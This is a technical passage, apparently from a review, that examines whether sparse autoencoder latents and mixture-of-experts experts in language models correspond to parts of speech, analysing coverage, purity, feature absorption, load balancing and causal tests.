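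Grindrod gives an example from *Moby-Dick*, using an autoencoder with 4,096 latents for a very small language model. On the word "growing", only four latents contribute noticeably. The strongest responds to "grow" and its other forms, and another responds to words ending in "-ing". The other two are harder to describe, but one seems to respond to words before "me" or "myself", and the other to verbs involving the body. Grindrod chose the example because it is unusually clean, but it shows why a latent for a word class is plausible. If "growing" can activate one latent for the word and another for its ending, "the" might activate one for the word and another for determiners.

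Browsing is a poor way to find such latents. Grindrod also lists the descriptions of 25 randomly chosen latents from the language model Gemma 2 2B, which include salt, roofing materials and sports injuries but no part of speech. The sample comes from five layers with 16,384 latents each. Even if every layer had a perfect latent for each of the 17 Universal Dependencies tags, a sample of 25 would contain at least one of them less than 3% of the time.

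### Building a group for each tag

Bondielli and colleagues started from the tags instead. Their autoencoder, a ready-made one from the research group EleutherAI, turns the 4,096 activations at one layer of LLaMA-3-8B into 131,072 latents. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on the sentences of the GUM treebank and encode the activations at layer 30, near the output.
2. Match the model's word pieces to the treebank's words by their position in the text, and use the latents of each word's leftmost piece.
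3. Keep the 130,246 latents that are active at least once.
4. For each tag, train a linear probe to separate its tokens from all others, with an L1 penalty that sets most weights to zero.
5. Rank the latents with positive weights from largest to smallest.
6. Go down the list until at least 95% of the tag's tokens activate one or more of the latents taken so far.

If T is the set of tokens with a given tag, the coverage of the first k latents on its list is

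coverage(k) = (number of tokens in T that activate at least one of the k latents) / (number of tokens in T),

and the tag's group consists of the first k latents for the smallest k that gives a coverage of 0.95.

This group is the shortest run of latents from the top of the list, so a smaller group may exist. A latent with a large weight counts towards the total even if it is active only on tokens that earlier latents already cover. Choosing the latent that adds the most new tokens at each step could produce smaller groups.

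Using the leftmost piece of each word makes the task harder for long words. LLaMA processes text from left to right, so when a noun is split into pieces, an ending such as "-tion" comes too late to help identify it.

### The size of the groups

The study gives the number of latents with non-zero weights for each tag and the percentage of them that the group needs. Multiplying the two gives the size of each group:

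| Tag | Latents with non-zero weights | Latents in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 645 | 4 |
| Punctuation | 2,129 | 7 |
| Particle | 1,694 | 8 |
| Determiner | 2,647 | 11 |
| Numeral | 1,001 | 12 |
| Adposition | 6,511 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunction | 3,762 | 17 |
| Pronoun | 2,623 | 20 |
| Symbol | 460 | 26 |
| Auxiliary | 2,651 | 28 |
| Noun | 10,043 | 34 |
| Interjection | 1,010 | 38 |
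| Verb | 7,404 | 52 |
| Proper noun | 5,252 | 60 |
| Adverb | 5,218 | 72 |
| Adjective | 8,877 | 81 |
| X | 916 | 82 |

The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. Bondielli and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among all 17 tags using only these latents, and report an accuracy of 0.89. This accuracy comes from a table covering 177,410 tokens, about 70% of the treebank, so the table probably includes text used for training. Cross-validation, which tests each part of the training text with a classifier trained on the other parts, gave 0.87.

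Some tags come close to having a single latent. The determiner probe gives latent 75751 a weight of about 5.5, far above the rest. Punctuation and coordinating conjunctions each have one dominant latent too, while the largest weight for adjectives is only 0.8. But a large weight does not mean high coverage. The probe multiplies each weight by the latent's activation, so a latent with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The study does not report the coverage or purity of latent 75751 alone, and the determiner group needed ten more latents to reach 95%. Latent 75751 could be a determiner latent that misses some unusual cases, or a latent for "the".

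Bondielli and colleagues lean towards explaining small groups as word detectors, and argue that a group's size mostly reflects how many different word forms the class has. In their test sentences where the determiner is always "the", the share of the determiner group that is active stays the same. It varies only when the sentences alternate between "a", "an" and no determiner.

Nouns fit this explanation less well. They have thousands of forms, far more than any closed class, yet their group has only 34 latents, fewer than half as many as the group for adjectives. If each latent responded to only one noun, 34 latents could not cover 95% of the nouns in a treebank, so at least some must respond to many different nouns, although they may also respond to other words.

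### High coverage, low purity

The procedure keeps adding latents until coverage on the training text reaches 95%, so that figure is guaranteed. On GUM's separate test portion, coverage was still at least 92% for every tag except symbols (89%) and X (73%), which shows that the groups do not merely fit one set of texts.

Purity was not a selection criterion. To test the groups on simpler material, Bondielli and colleagues put 160 nouns and 20 verbs into short sentences such as "I see the dog" and "I walk", some with an added adjective, adverb or punctuation mark. They predicted a tag for a word if any latent in that tag's group was active on it. This test produced the average coverage of 0.94 and purity of 0.19 mentioned earlier. Dividing coverage by purity shows that a typical word activated about five groups, usually including its own.

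The "any latent" rule explains much of this. Suppose each latent in a group of k is active on a share q of the tokens outside the class, independently of the others. The share of outside tokens that activate at least one of them is

f = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each latent is active on 1% of the words outside its class (q), the share of those words that activate at least one latent in the group (f) is 10% for the 11 determiner latents and 56% for the 81 adjective latents. With a coverage of 0.95 and the classes' frequencies in GUM, purity would be about 0.44 for determiners and 0.11 for adjectives, so most of the words that activate the adjective group would not be adjectives. Real latents overlap, so the actual figures differ, but adding a latent can never make a group less active on words outside its class.

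The threshold of zero adds to the problem because it treats a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. With the same 498 latents, the 17-way classifier reaches a purity of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.93 for determiners, partly because it uses the strength of each activation and can give latents negative weights. So the latents contain enough information to separate the classes fairly well, but checking only whether any latent in a group is active discards much of it.

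The test sentences also exaggerate the overlap, because some latents respond to the first token of any sentence. When the researchers put "1." in front of "I saw the cute cat", these activations moved from "I" to "1". The first token makes up half of "I walk" but only a small fraction of ordinary text. In all four families of test sentences, purity rises as the sentences get longer, for instance from 0.162 for a pronoun and a verb to 0.191 when an adverb and a punctuation mark are added. We would expect this if the first token caused many of the false alarms, although the added words may also be easier to classify.

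### What the distinctiveness score measures

For ordinary text, Bondielli and colleagues measured overlap with a score called distinctiveness. Let M(c, g) be the share of class c's tokens that activate the group for class g. The score is

D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, g),

with the sum running over all 17 groups. If every group were equally active on a class, D would be 1/17, or 0.06. The average was 0.27.

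A distinctiveness score of 1 means that the tokens of a class activate no group other than their own, because the score is calculated from the tokens of one class across all the groups. The researchers instead interpret it as meaning that a group is active only on its own class. For example, if a text has 2,000 nouns and 1,000 determiners, the noun group might be active on every token and the determiner group only on determiners. Nouns then activate only the noun group, so their distinctiveness is 1, although a third of the tokens that activate this group are determiners. Determiners activate both groups, so their distinctiveness is 0.5, although the determiner group has perfect purity.

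The score is still informative if we read it the right way. Dividing a class's coverage by its distinctiveness gives the average number of groups that its tokens activate:

| Tag | Coverage | Distinctiveness | Groups active on an average token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 0.977 | 0.350 | 2.8 |
| Noun | 0.949 | 0.336 | 2.8 |
| Adjective | 0.944 | 0.305 | 3.1 |
| Verb | 0.952 | 0.303 | 3.1 |
| Pronoun | 0.970 | 0.225 | 4.3 |
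| X | 0.727 | 0.122 | 6.0 |
| Interjection | 0.924 | 0.093 | 9.9 |

A determiner therefore activates, on average, its own group and nearly two others. Interjections activate almost ten groups, perhaps because GUM gives this tag to words such as "like", "well" and "God", which usually belong to other classes.

When all 17 tags are weighted by their frequency in GUM, an average of about 3.3 groups are active per token, and at most one of them is correct. The combined purity of the groups is about 0.29, which is better than the 0.19 on the short sentences, but roughly seven in ten group activations are still on words of another class.

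### How much the words alone explain

Bondielli and colleagues checked for memorised words with a random-tag control like Hewitt and Liang's, and also compared the latents with the model's raw activations. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags, with each tag counted equally:

| Input to the probe | Tags | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, layer 30 | real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
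| Latents, layer 30 | random | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | real | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word-piece vectors, before any layer | real | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The last row makes it hard to accept the researchers' conclusion, based on the gap between 0.88 and 0.54, that word identity plays a minor role. The vectors that enter the first layer contain no information about the surrounding words, so a probe that uses them has to give "that" the same tag every time, yet it does exactly as well as the latents at layer 30. The random tags rule out a probe that memorises an arbitrary list, but not one that relies on similarities between words, which are already present in these vectors. Scores on words that can take several tags would show what the latents add.

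Probes also work better on the raw activations than on the latents, so the autoencoder loses some information about word classes. Bondielli and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but argue that latents are useful because they show where the information is. A further control supports this. When they replaced half of the 498 latents with random ones, the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.69, and when they replaced all of them it fell to 0.24.

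### Early and late layers

At layer 30 the model is close to predicting the next word, so a latent that is active on "the" might be promoting nouns. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared latents in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B with the vectors that model uses to read and to predict tokens. In early layers, many latents were tuned to recognise a set of similar input tokens, and almost none promoted a set of similar output tokens. By the final layer, over half did promote such a set. Tagging only the current word, as in the GUM study, could misdescribe latents that promote output tokens.

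Bondielli and colleagues repeated much of their analysis at two earlier layers:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in all groups | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Latents for nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Latents for proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Latents for adpositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Latents for subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| Accuracy of the 17-way classifier | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
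| Average distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

They describe the results as stable, which is true of the totals and the accuracy, but the groups change a good deal. At layer 2, the average distinctiveness is 0.15, which means that a typical token activates about six groups, twice as many as at layer 15. The latents in the small noun group at layer 2 may therefore respond to many kinds of word.

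### Why a class latent can have gaps

A class could also need several latents because of the way autoencoders are trained. Suppose the model represents "the" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for determiners and one for the word itself. An autoencoder could represent this with two latents, both active at 1. Or it could give the latent for "the" a unit vector halfway between the two and activate it at √2, about 1.41. Both versions reproduce the model's activations exactly, but the second uses one active latent instead of two, and the sum of its latent activations is 1.41 instead of 2. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favours the second. The determiner latent then stays inactive on "the" but still responds to "a" and "this".

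In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on synthetic data with four features. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the common feature's latent was inactive whenever both occurred, and the rarer feature's latent represented both. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

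Their main evidence from language models concerns spelling. One latent in Gemma 2 2B seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a component for the initial S. Switching off this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Once the researchers removed the S component, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser autoencoders.

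Determiners meet the conditions for absorption, because every normal use of "the" is also a use of a determiner. Since "the" makes up 57% of the determiner tokens in GUM, a determiner latent that did not activate on "the" would have a coverage of at most 0.43, even with perfect purity. The missing tokens would all be the same word, so per-word shares would show the gap. A researcher could check latent 75751 by listing the determiners on which it is inactive and seeing which latents are active there. The group method of Bondielli and colleagues hides such gaps, because a latent for "the" in the same group would fill them.

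*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, extends the absorption measure to include cases where the general latent is only weakened or where several latents share the missing part. The original measure does not count either case, so Chanin and colleagues think their own rates are probably too low.

A class latent can also disappear completely when narrower latents replace it, which researchers call feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In the GUM study, one latent dominates the punctuation probe, so punctuation may not have split completely in that autoencoder. Splitting is less of a problem than absorption because the parts are easy to recognise. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents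 for words starting with a lower-case and an upper-case L, and a probe that used both did clearly better than a probe that used only one.

Making an autoencoder less sparse does not solve the problem. In these spelling tests, latents from less sparse autoencoders tended to have higher coverage but lower purity. None of the latents matched an ordinary linear probe on average. Whether a network seems to have a clean determiner latent may therefore depend on the autoencoder's sparsity as well as on the network.

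### Latents for single words and for half the vocabulary

Sparse autoencoders contain latents for single function words, as we would expect if small closed-class groups consist of word detectors. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million latents in six language models for those that respond to one word and its variants. Of the 26,594 they classified by type of word, 1,225 respond to function words and 13,827 to ordinary nouns.

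Single-word latents are a small minority in all of these models. In GPT-2 Small, a strict test found 364 among nearly 295,000 latents, and 91% of those 364 were in the first layer. The test may miss some, because it requires a latent's highest activation to be well above its second highest. A latent that responded equally to every "the" would fail.

The results also depended on the autoencoder. The strict test found single-word latents 46 times as often in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama-3.1-8B, whose autoencoders come from a different family. Part of the difference came from the test, and a method based on the latents' directions found 2,872 single-word latents in the Llama autoencoders. Bondielli and colleagues used only one autoencoder per layer, so another autoencoder might divide determiners differently.

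Other latents are much broader than a single word class. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. They compared these latents with part-of-speech tags for about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English. Most single classes, such as verbs, predicted the latents poorly. Nouns and proper nouns together did better, as did a class of "meaningful words" that combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For many of these latents in early layers, the meaningful-words class reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8.

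Since the class and the latent are both either on or off here, this area has a simple form:

area = ½ × (1 + purity − share of class members among tokens that do not select the latent).

A value of 0.8 means that the two shares differ by 0.6. For example, 80% of the tokens that select a latent might be content words, compared with 20% of the rest. This clearly links the latent to the division between content words and function words, but not to a single part of speech.

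Latents like these could help explain the small noun group at layer 2 of LLaMA. A latent that responds to most content words covers many nouns and has low purity for them. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models and autoencoders. Checking the selection rates of the 12 noun latents would test it.

Sun and colleagues also found that broad latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. In one pair, the first latent is active on content words and the second on proper nouns and function words such as "the", "in" and "a". The second would be active on most determiners, but calling it a determiner latent would be wrong.

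### What a single latent can do

Like the GUM study, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that probes work better on raw activations than on latents. They compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B, and tested whether adding latent probes to five ordinary probing methods improved results. Latent probes did best on the validation data in 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on new data. They also did not help with small training sets, rare classes or wrong labels.

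Two individual latents from this study are more relevant to grammar. One detects the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, but its score falls to 0.64 in French because it does not respond to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", suggests that it detects a meaning, but it depends heavily on the English words. A supposed noun latent could also depend on the words of one language, and testing it in a second language would be a simple check.

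The other latent seems to respond to ungrammatical text. It scored only 0.76 on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, but many of its apparent errors were on mislabelled sentences. The researchers had three language models vote on the correct labels. Where the vote contradicted the original label, the latent was more accurate than both an ordinary probe and a probe with 128 latents. A single latent can therefore track a fairly abstract grammatical property, at least roughly.

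The evidence that some latents represent more than particular words is better for grammatical features such as number and tense. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. For each of 23 languages, they trained probes to detect features such as plural number or past tense in a sentence, and found the 32 latents that most influenced each probe. For the same feature in different languages, up to about 21 of the 32 latents were the same (an intersection over union of 50%). One latent was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have it.

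A latent that responds to plurals in unrelated languages cannot be detecting an English -s. But even here the information was spread over several latents, with a few having most of the influence and many others a little. The sets for different features also overlapped, by 14% on average and by 41% for singular number and masculine gender. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the larger overlap to words that mark both features at once, such as the French pronoun "il". Their probes summed activations over whole sentences, so these results do not show which words activate the latents. But the researchers also inspected some latents directly and found ones that respond to plural nouns and to past tense in several languages.

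They then picked one latent for each feature by hand and set it to an unusually high or low value while Llama translated sentences. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation without changing the other features. For some features, however, one latent was often not enough. The researchers also had to adjust the values for each feature and language, and extreme values sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

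## Experts that receive particular word classes

To decide whether a token selects a neuron or a sparse autoencoder latent, a researcher has to choose a threshold. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router makes the selection as part of the computation. If x is the list of a token's activations, each layer of experts (small feed-forward networks) works in three steps:

1. The router computes a score for each expert, hᵢ = wᵢ · x, using weights wᵢ that it learned in training.
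2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights gᵢ.
3. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs, y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts in each of its 32 layers, and a router in each layer picks two of them for each token. The router scores each expert with a weighted sum of activations, as a linear probe does, but its training uses no part-of-speech tags.

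There is still a threshold, but it differs from token to token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) expresses it as a margin: the router selects an expert for a token if the expert's score is above the k-th highest score among the other experts. Every token therefore gets k experts, even if none suits it well. Researchers still have to make some choices, such as whether to count all k experts or only the top one. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) add in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert may contribute almost nothing to the layer's output, so they also measure the size of its contribution.

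### How even use limits purity

Selection rate, coverage and purity have the same definitions for experts as for other units, but the selection rates of experts in the same layer are not independent. If the router sends each token to k of the layer's N experts, the selection rates add up to k, so they average k/N.

Without intervention, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing term in the training loss, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write as

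N × Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. Take four experts, one expert per token, and Pᵢ equal to fᵢ. The term is 1 if each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, 2 if two experts get half each, and 4 if one expert gets everything.

Even use makes a pure expert for a rare class impossible. With 64 experts and eight per token, each expert receives an eighth of all tokens. Coordinating conjunctions make up 2.4% of the tokens in a sample of the OntoNotes corpus, so even an expert that received all of them would have a purity of only 0.19. The other four fifths of its tokens would have to come from elsewhere. The table shows the highest possible purity for three classes, using their frequencies in that sample:

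| Experts per token | Share per expert | Coordinating conjunctions (2.4%) | Determiners (10.0%) | Nouns (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 8 of 64 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 60 | 0.067 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For common classes, coverage is limited instead. An expert that receives an eighth of all tokens can cover at most 69% of the nouns. Lift over the base rate equals coverage divided by selection rate, so if a model selects k of its N experts per token and uses them evenly, lift cannot exceed N/k, which is 4 for Mixtral.

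Real routers are not perfectly balanced, and how much their experts specialise also depends on how much text the balancing covers. Qiu and colleagues explain that common training software balances the experts within small batches of only a few texts. If those texts are all computer code, the loss pushes code tokens towards every expert. In models trained this way, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code, mathematics or literature. When the researchers balanced over much larger batches, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) similarly describes more specialised experts in a model balanced without such a loss than in one balanced with it.

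Small batches should interfere less with word-class experts than with topic experts, because almost every English text contains plenty of determiners, nouns and verbs. An expert can receive most of the determiners in each batch without unbalancing the load, as long as it doesn't receive too many other tokens.

### Parts of speech in six models

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran six models on 5,000 OntoNotes sentences, about 116,000 tokens. For each tag and layer, they ranked the experts by how many of the tag's tokens they received and calculated the share that went to the top k. They compared this share with k/N, the share the top k would receive if the tokens were split equally among all N experts.

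That baseline makes sense if a token counts once for each expert it selects. The score is then the average class coverage of the k experts that receive the most tokens of the class. For determiners, the results were:

| Model | Experts per token | Even use | Coverage, average layer | Coverage, best layer | Purity in best layer, if use is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 55% | 87% | 0.35 |
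| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 25% | 52% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 52% | 72% | 0.58 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 55% | 67% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 6 of 64 | 9.4% | 43% | 68% | 0.73 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 6.7% | 44% | 58% | 0.88 |

The last column, which is not in the study, is calculated from the coverage and the 10% base rate. It assumes that these experts have average selection rates. They probably receive more tokens than average, which would make their purity lower than shown.

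Mixtral has the highest coverage, averaging 87% in its best layer, so at least 74% of determiners there must select the same two experts. The name "determiner expert" would fairly describe where determiners go, but not what these experts process. About two thirds of the tokens they receive are not determiners, even on the generous assumption that all experts are used equally.

Punctuation is more concentrated than determiners in all six models, with averages of 57% to 66%. Nouns range from 28% in Qwen to 51% in DBRX.

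The measure can make a popular expert look specialised. If two of Mixtral's experts each received 40% of all tokens, with the usual mixture of classes, every tag would score at least 40%. The proper baseline for an expert's coverage is its own selection rate rather than k/N.

Antoine and colleagues' second measure avoids this problem. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tags an expert receives and the tags in the corpus:

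KL = Σ P(tag | expert) × log [ P(tag | expert) / P(tag) ].

The fraction in brackets is the lift, so KL is the average log lift over the tokens the expert receives. An expert that receives many tokens but an ordinary mixture of tags scores zero. The mean over experts was 0.23 for Mixtral and 0.73 for Qwen. If the logarithms are natural, these are typical lifts of about 1.3 and 2.1. The most specialised expert in each layer averaged 0.40 in Mixtral and 1.92 in Qwen, or lifts of about 1.5 and 6.8. The balancing limit would lead us to expect lower scores for Mixtral, since it has fewer experts and each receives a larger share of the tokens.

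### Word classes or words

Antoine and colleagues also recorded each token's path, meaning the experts the router selects for it in each layer, and trained a small neural network to predict the token's part-of-speech tag from it. Accuracy ranged from 0.75 for OLMoE to 0.89 for Phi-3.5-MoE. Using only the top expert in each layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.03.

A rule that gives each word its most frequent tag scored 0.91 on the same data, higher than the classifier scored with any of the paths. Antoine and colleagues reply that the task is harder with paths because they contain no explicit information about a word's form, but the paths may well contain that information implicitly. Two of eight experts can be chosen in 28 ways at each layer, so 32 layers offer more than enough combinations to identify every word in the vocabulary. The researchers also divided the data by token, so the classifier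 could learn the usual path of "the" in training and then be tested on the same word. Testing only on words absent from the training data would prevent this.

The classifier was also at a disadvantage because it received the experts' index numbers as inputs, which suggest an order that the experts don't have. This would matter most in models with many experts, and the three models with 60 or 64 experts did have the lowest accuracies.

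Other studies suggest that the importance of word identity varies with depth and with the model. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, put the word "apple" into everyday and programming contexts. The first layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b routed it to mostly the same experts in both, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict from the token alone whether a model would route it to a given expert. The average F1 was 0.56 in a late layer of OLMoE but only 0.30 in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, where always answering "yes" would score about 0.22. A probe using sparse autoencoder latents, which can reflect context, reached 0.74 for OLMoE and 0.73 for gpt-oss-20b.

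Wang and colleagues also prove that tokens with similar activations must get similar router scores, because the router is a linear map. If determiners already have similar activations when they reach a layer, the router will tend to send them to the same experts even if it has learned nothing about determiners.

In a small experiment, an untrained router produced about a quarter as much grouping by word category as a trained one. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained an English–German model with eight experts in every other layer. They sorted test words into three categories: lexical (such as irregular forms), grammatical (such as agreement) and syntactic (such as words that organise clauses). The mutual information between category and expert, which is zero when the two are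 unrelated, peaked at 0.115 in the trained model, compared with 0.027 for an untrained router and 0.002 for random routing. Antoine and colleagues compared their models only with even use of the experts, so part of the specialisation they found could also arise without router training.

### One speciality or several

Lasy and colleagues argue that experts specialise in collections of unrelated things. One of their automatically generated descriptions of an expert combines instructions for the C programming language with herbs and spices. They give two reasons to expect this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, and load balancing within small batches spreads each topic over many experts.

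Lasy and colleagues first computed lift for sources of text instead of word classes. For 16 sources, including scientific papers and computer code, they divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of the whole corpus. Most ratios in gpt-oss-20b were close to 1. This is good evidence against experts for whole subjects, but it has little bearing on grammar. Determiners are common in nearly all kinds of prose, so a perfect determiner expert could also have ratios near 1 for most sources. They acknowledge that experts might specialise in syntactic categories found across the sources.

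The second test is more relevant. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that best predicted its selection, and sorted the latents into about 50 clusters by the meaning of their descriptions. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. However, a determiner expert's latents might also be spread over many clusters, because latents for "the" in court rulings and "a" in recipes could have quite different descriptions.

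Herbst and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They had a language model describe each expert from the 20 passages to which the expert contributed most. A second language model then used the description to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where it was not. For most experts, the second model's F1 score was above 0.8.

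When Lasy and colleagues tested this method, it averaged an F1 of 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. Their own method, which builds the description from many latents, reached 0.60 and 0.49. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from differences in their tests. Herbst and colleagues used ten active and ten inactive passages, so always answering "active" would give an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 active and 85 inactive passages, which lowers that figure to 0.26, and they did not restrict the active passages to the strongest ones.

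The two findings are compatible if an expert has one dominant use and many weaker ones, because the 20 strongest passages would show only the dominant one. In both of Lasy and colleagues' models, an expert receives about an eighth of all tokens, so an expert used mainly for closing brackets would also receive many other tokens.

### What an expert receives and what it promotes

Herbst and colleagues distinguish the tokens an expert receives from the words its output makes more likely, which parallels the distinction between input-side and output-side neurons. They divided the vocabulary into clusters and measured how far each expert's tokens differ from the average for its layer, then did the same for the words it promotes. Specialisation in promoted words rose sharply in the last layers of OLMoE, more so with 5,000 clusters than with ten. They conclude that late experts perform precise tasks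 instead of covering broad subjects. But using more clusters tends to raise such a score anyway, much as splitting clusters raises their purity, so the difference between ten and 5,000 clusters is weaker evidence than the rise across layers.

One of the study's examples, expert 0 in layer 15 of ERNIE-4.5, is close to a word-class expert. It responds to coordinating conjunctions, and in "boots and the like" it is active on "and" and promotes "like" and "alike". The promoted words alone would not show that the expert responds to conjunctions. A table of its contexts also includes "that" and "to", which are not coordinating conjunctions, and the study reports no purity or coverage for it.

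The researchers also searched for single neurons inside the experts that detect parts of speech and other properties. The best neurons in mixture-of-experts models did better than the best in ordinary models. However, the probes for each expert used only the tokens routed to it, which can change the balance of positive and negative examples. If 90% of an expert's tokens were determiners, for example, always answering "determiner" would give an F1 of 0.95.

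### Experts small enough for function words

The limit on purity almost disappears when a layer has many experts and each token uses few of them. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a model of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 tiny experts in each of its eight layers. The model's router compares a token's position in a 64-dimensional space with a learned position for each expert. A token uses up to 12 experts per layer, so an average expert receives about 1% of tokens, far fewer than the 24.7% that are function words.

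In the first layer, they found 77 experts whose odds of receiving a function word were more than ten times higher than usual. At this base rate, their purity is at least about 0.77, and the top specialists exceeded 0.98. Judging by the words they promote, some specialize in narrower groups of words, such as "or", "and" and "but", or "Her", "She" and "Our".

Function words are also the most frequent words, so the router might be sorting by frequency. To test this, Ternovtsii and Bilak compared 15 pairs of function and content words with similar frequencies, and the router still separated the two kinds at every layer. They also found that frequent content words such as "time" and "city" grouped better with other content words than with function words. This is good evidence that the router isn't just sorting by frequency, but a router that had memorised a list of function words would pass both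 tests. The 0.98 purity figure also pools all function words, so purity for determiners alone could be much lower.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts*, found nearly the reverse pattern in a model with 16 experts per layer and another unusual router. One expert received 71% of proper nouns, while the router spread function words and punctuation widely. The result for punctuation also conflicts with Antoine and colleagues' data, in which punctuation is the most concentrated major class. The models differ in number of experts, router and balancing method, and no experiment varies these one at a time. An expert's preferred word class in one model is therefore a poor guide to what experts do in another.

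### Paths as units

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, propose studying a token's path through the experts instead of the individual experts. They followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced text, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in code. A detector for the character alone could not distinguish these uses, so paths depend on context as well as spelling.

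The paths they describe in gpt-oss-20b mostly group words by meaning, such as "overseas" with its Chinese equivalents. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) found paths closer to word classes, including some for punctuation, function words and verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained". These paths appeared with standard routers as well as with the researchers' own design. The researchers show pictures of each path's most frequent words but don't report purity or coverage.

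The large number of possible paths also makes it easy to get high purity by chance. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by their top expert in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. Each layer has 32 experts, so there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and a path taken by only a few tokens can easily be pure. A test on held-out words would therefore be especially useful here.

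## Testing whether the network uses the unit

A neuron, a latent or a path through the experts can closely match a word class even if nothing else in the network depends on it. To test whether the network uses the unit, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see what the network does differently.

### From selectivity to use

The argument that a network uses a unit to handle determiners needs three premises:

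1. The unit's activation is high on determiners and low on other tokens.
2. Changing that activation changes what the network computes afterwards.
3. The change affects determiners, or the words that depend on them, more than it affects everything else.

Tagged text can show that a unit is selective, but only an intervention can support the other two premises. Later layers might give the unit weights close to zero, or get the same information from a different unit. For example, the compressed encoding that the later layers receive could lose part of what distinguishes role 9. Sparse autoencoder latents are even further from the model's own computation, because a separate network calculates them. Bondielli and colleagues say that their probe weights are not direct causal evidence, and that it would take further interventions to show that the model uses the units.

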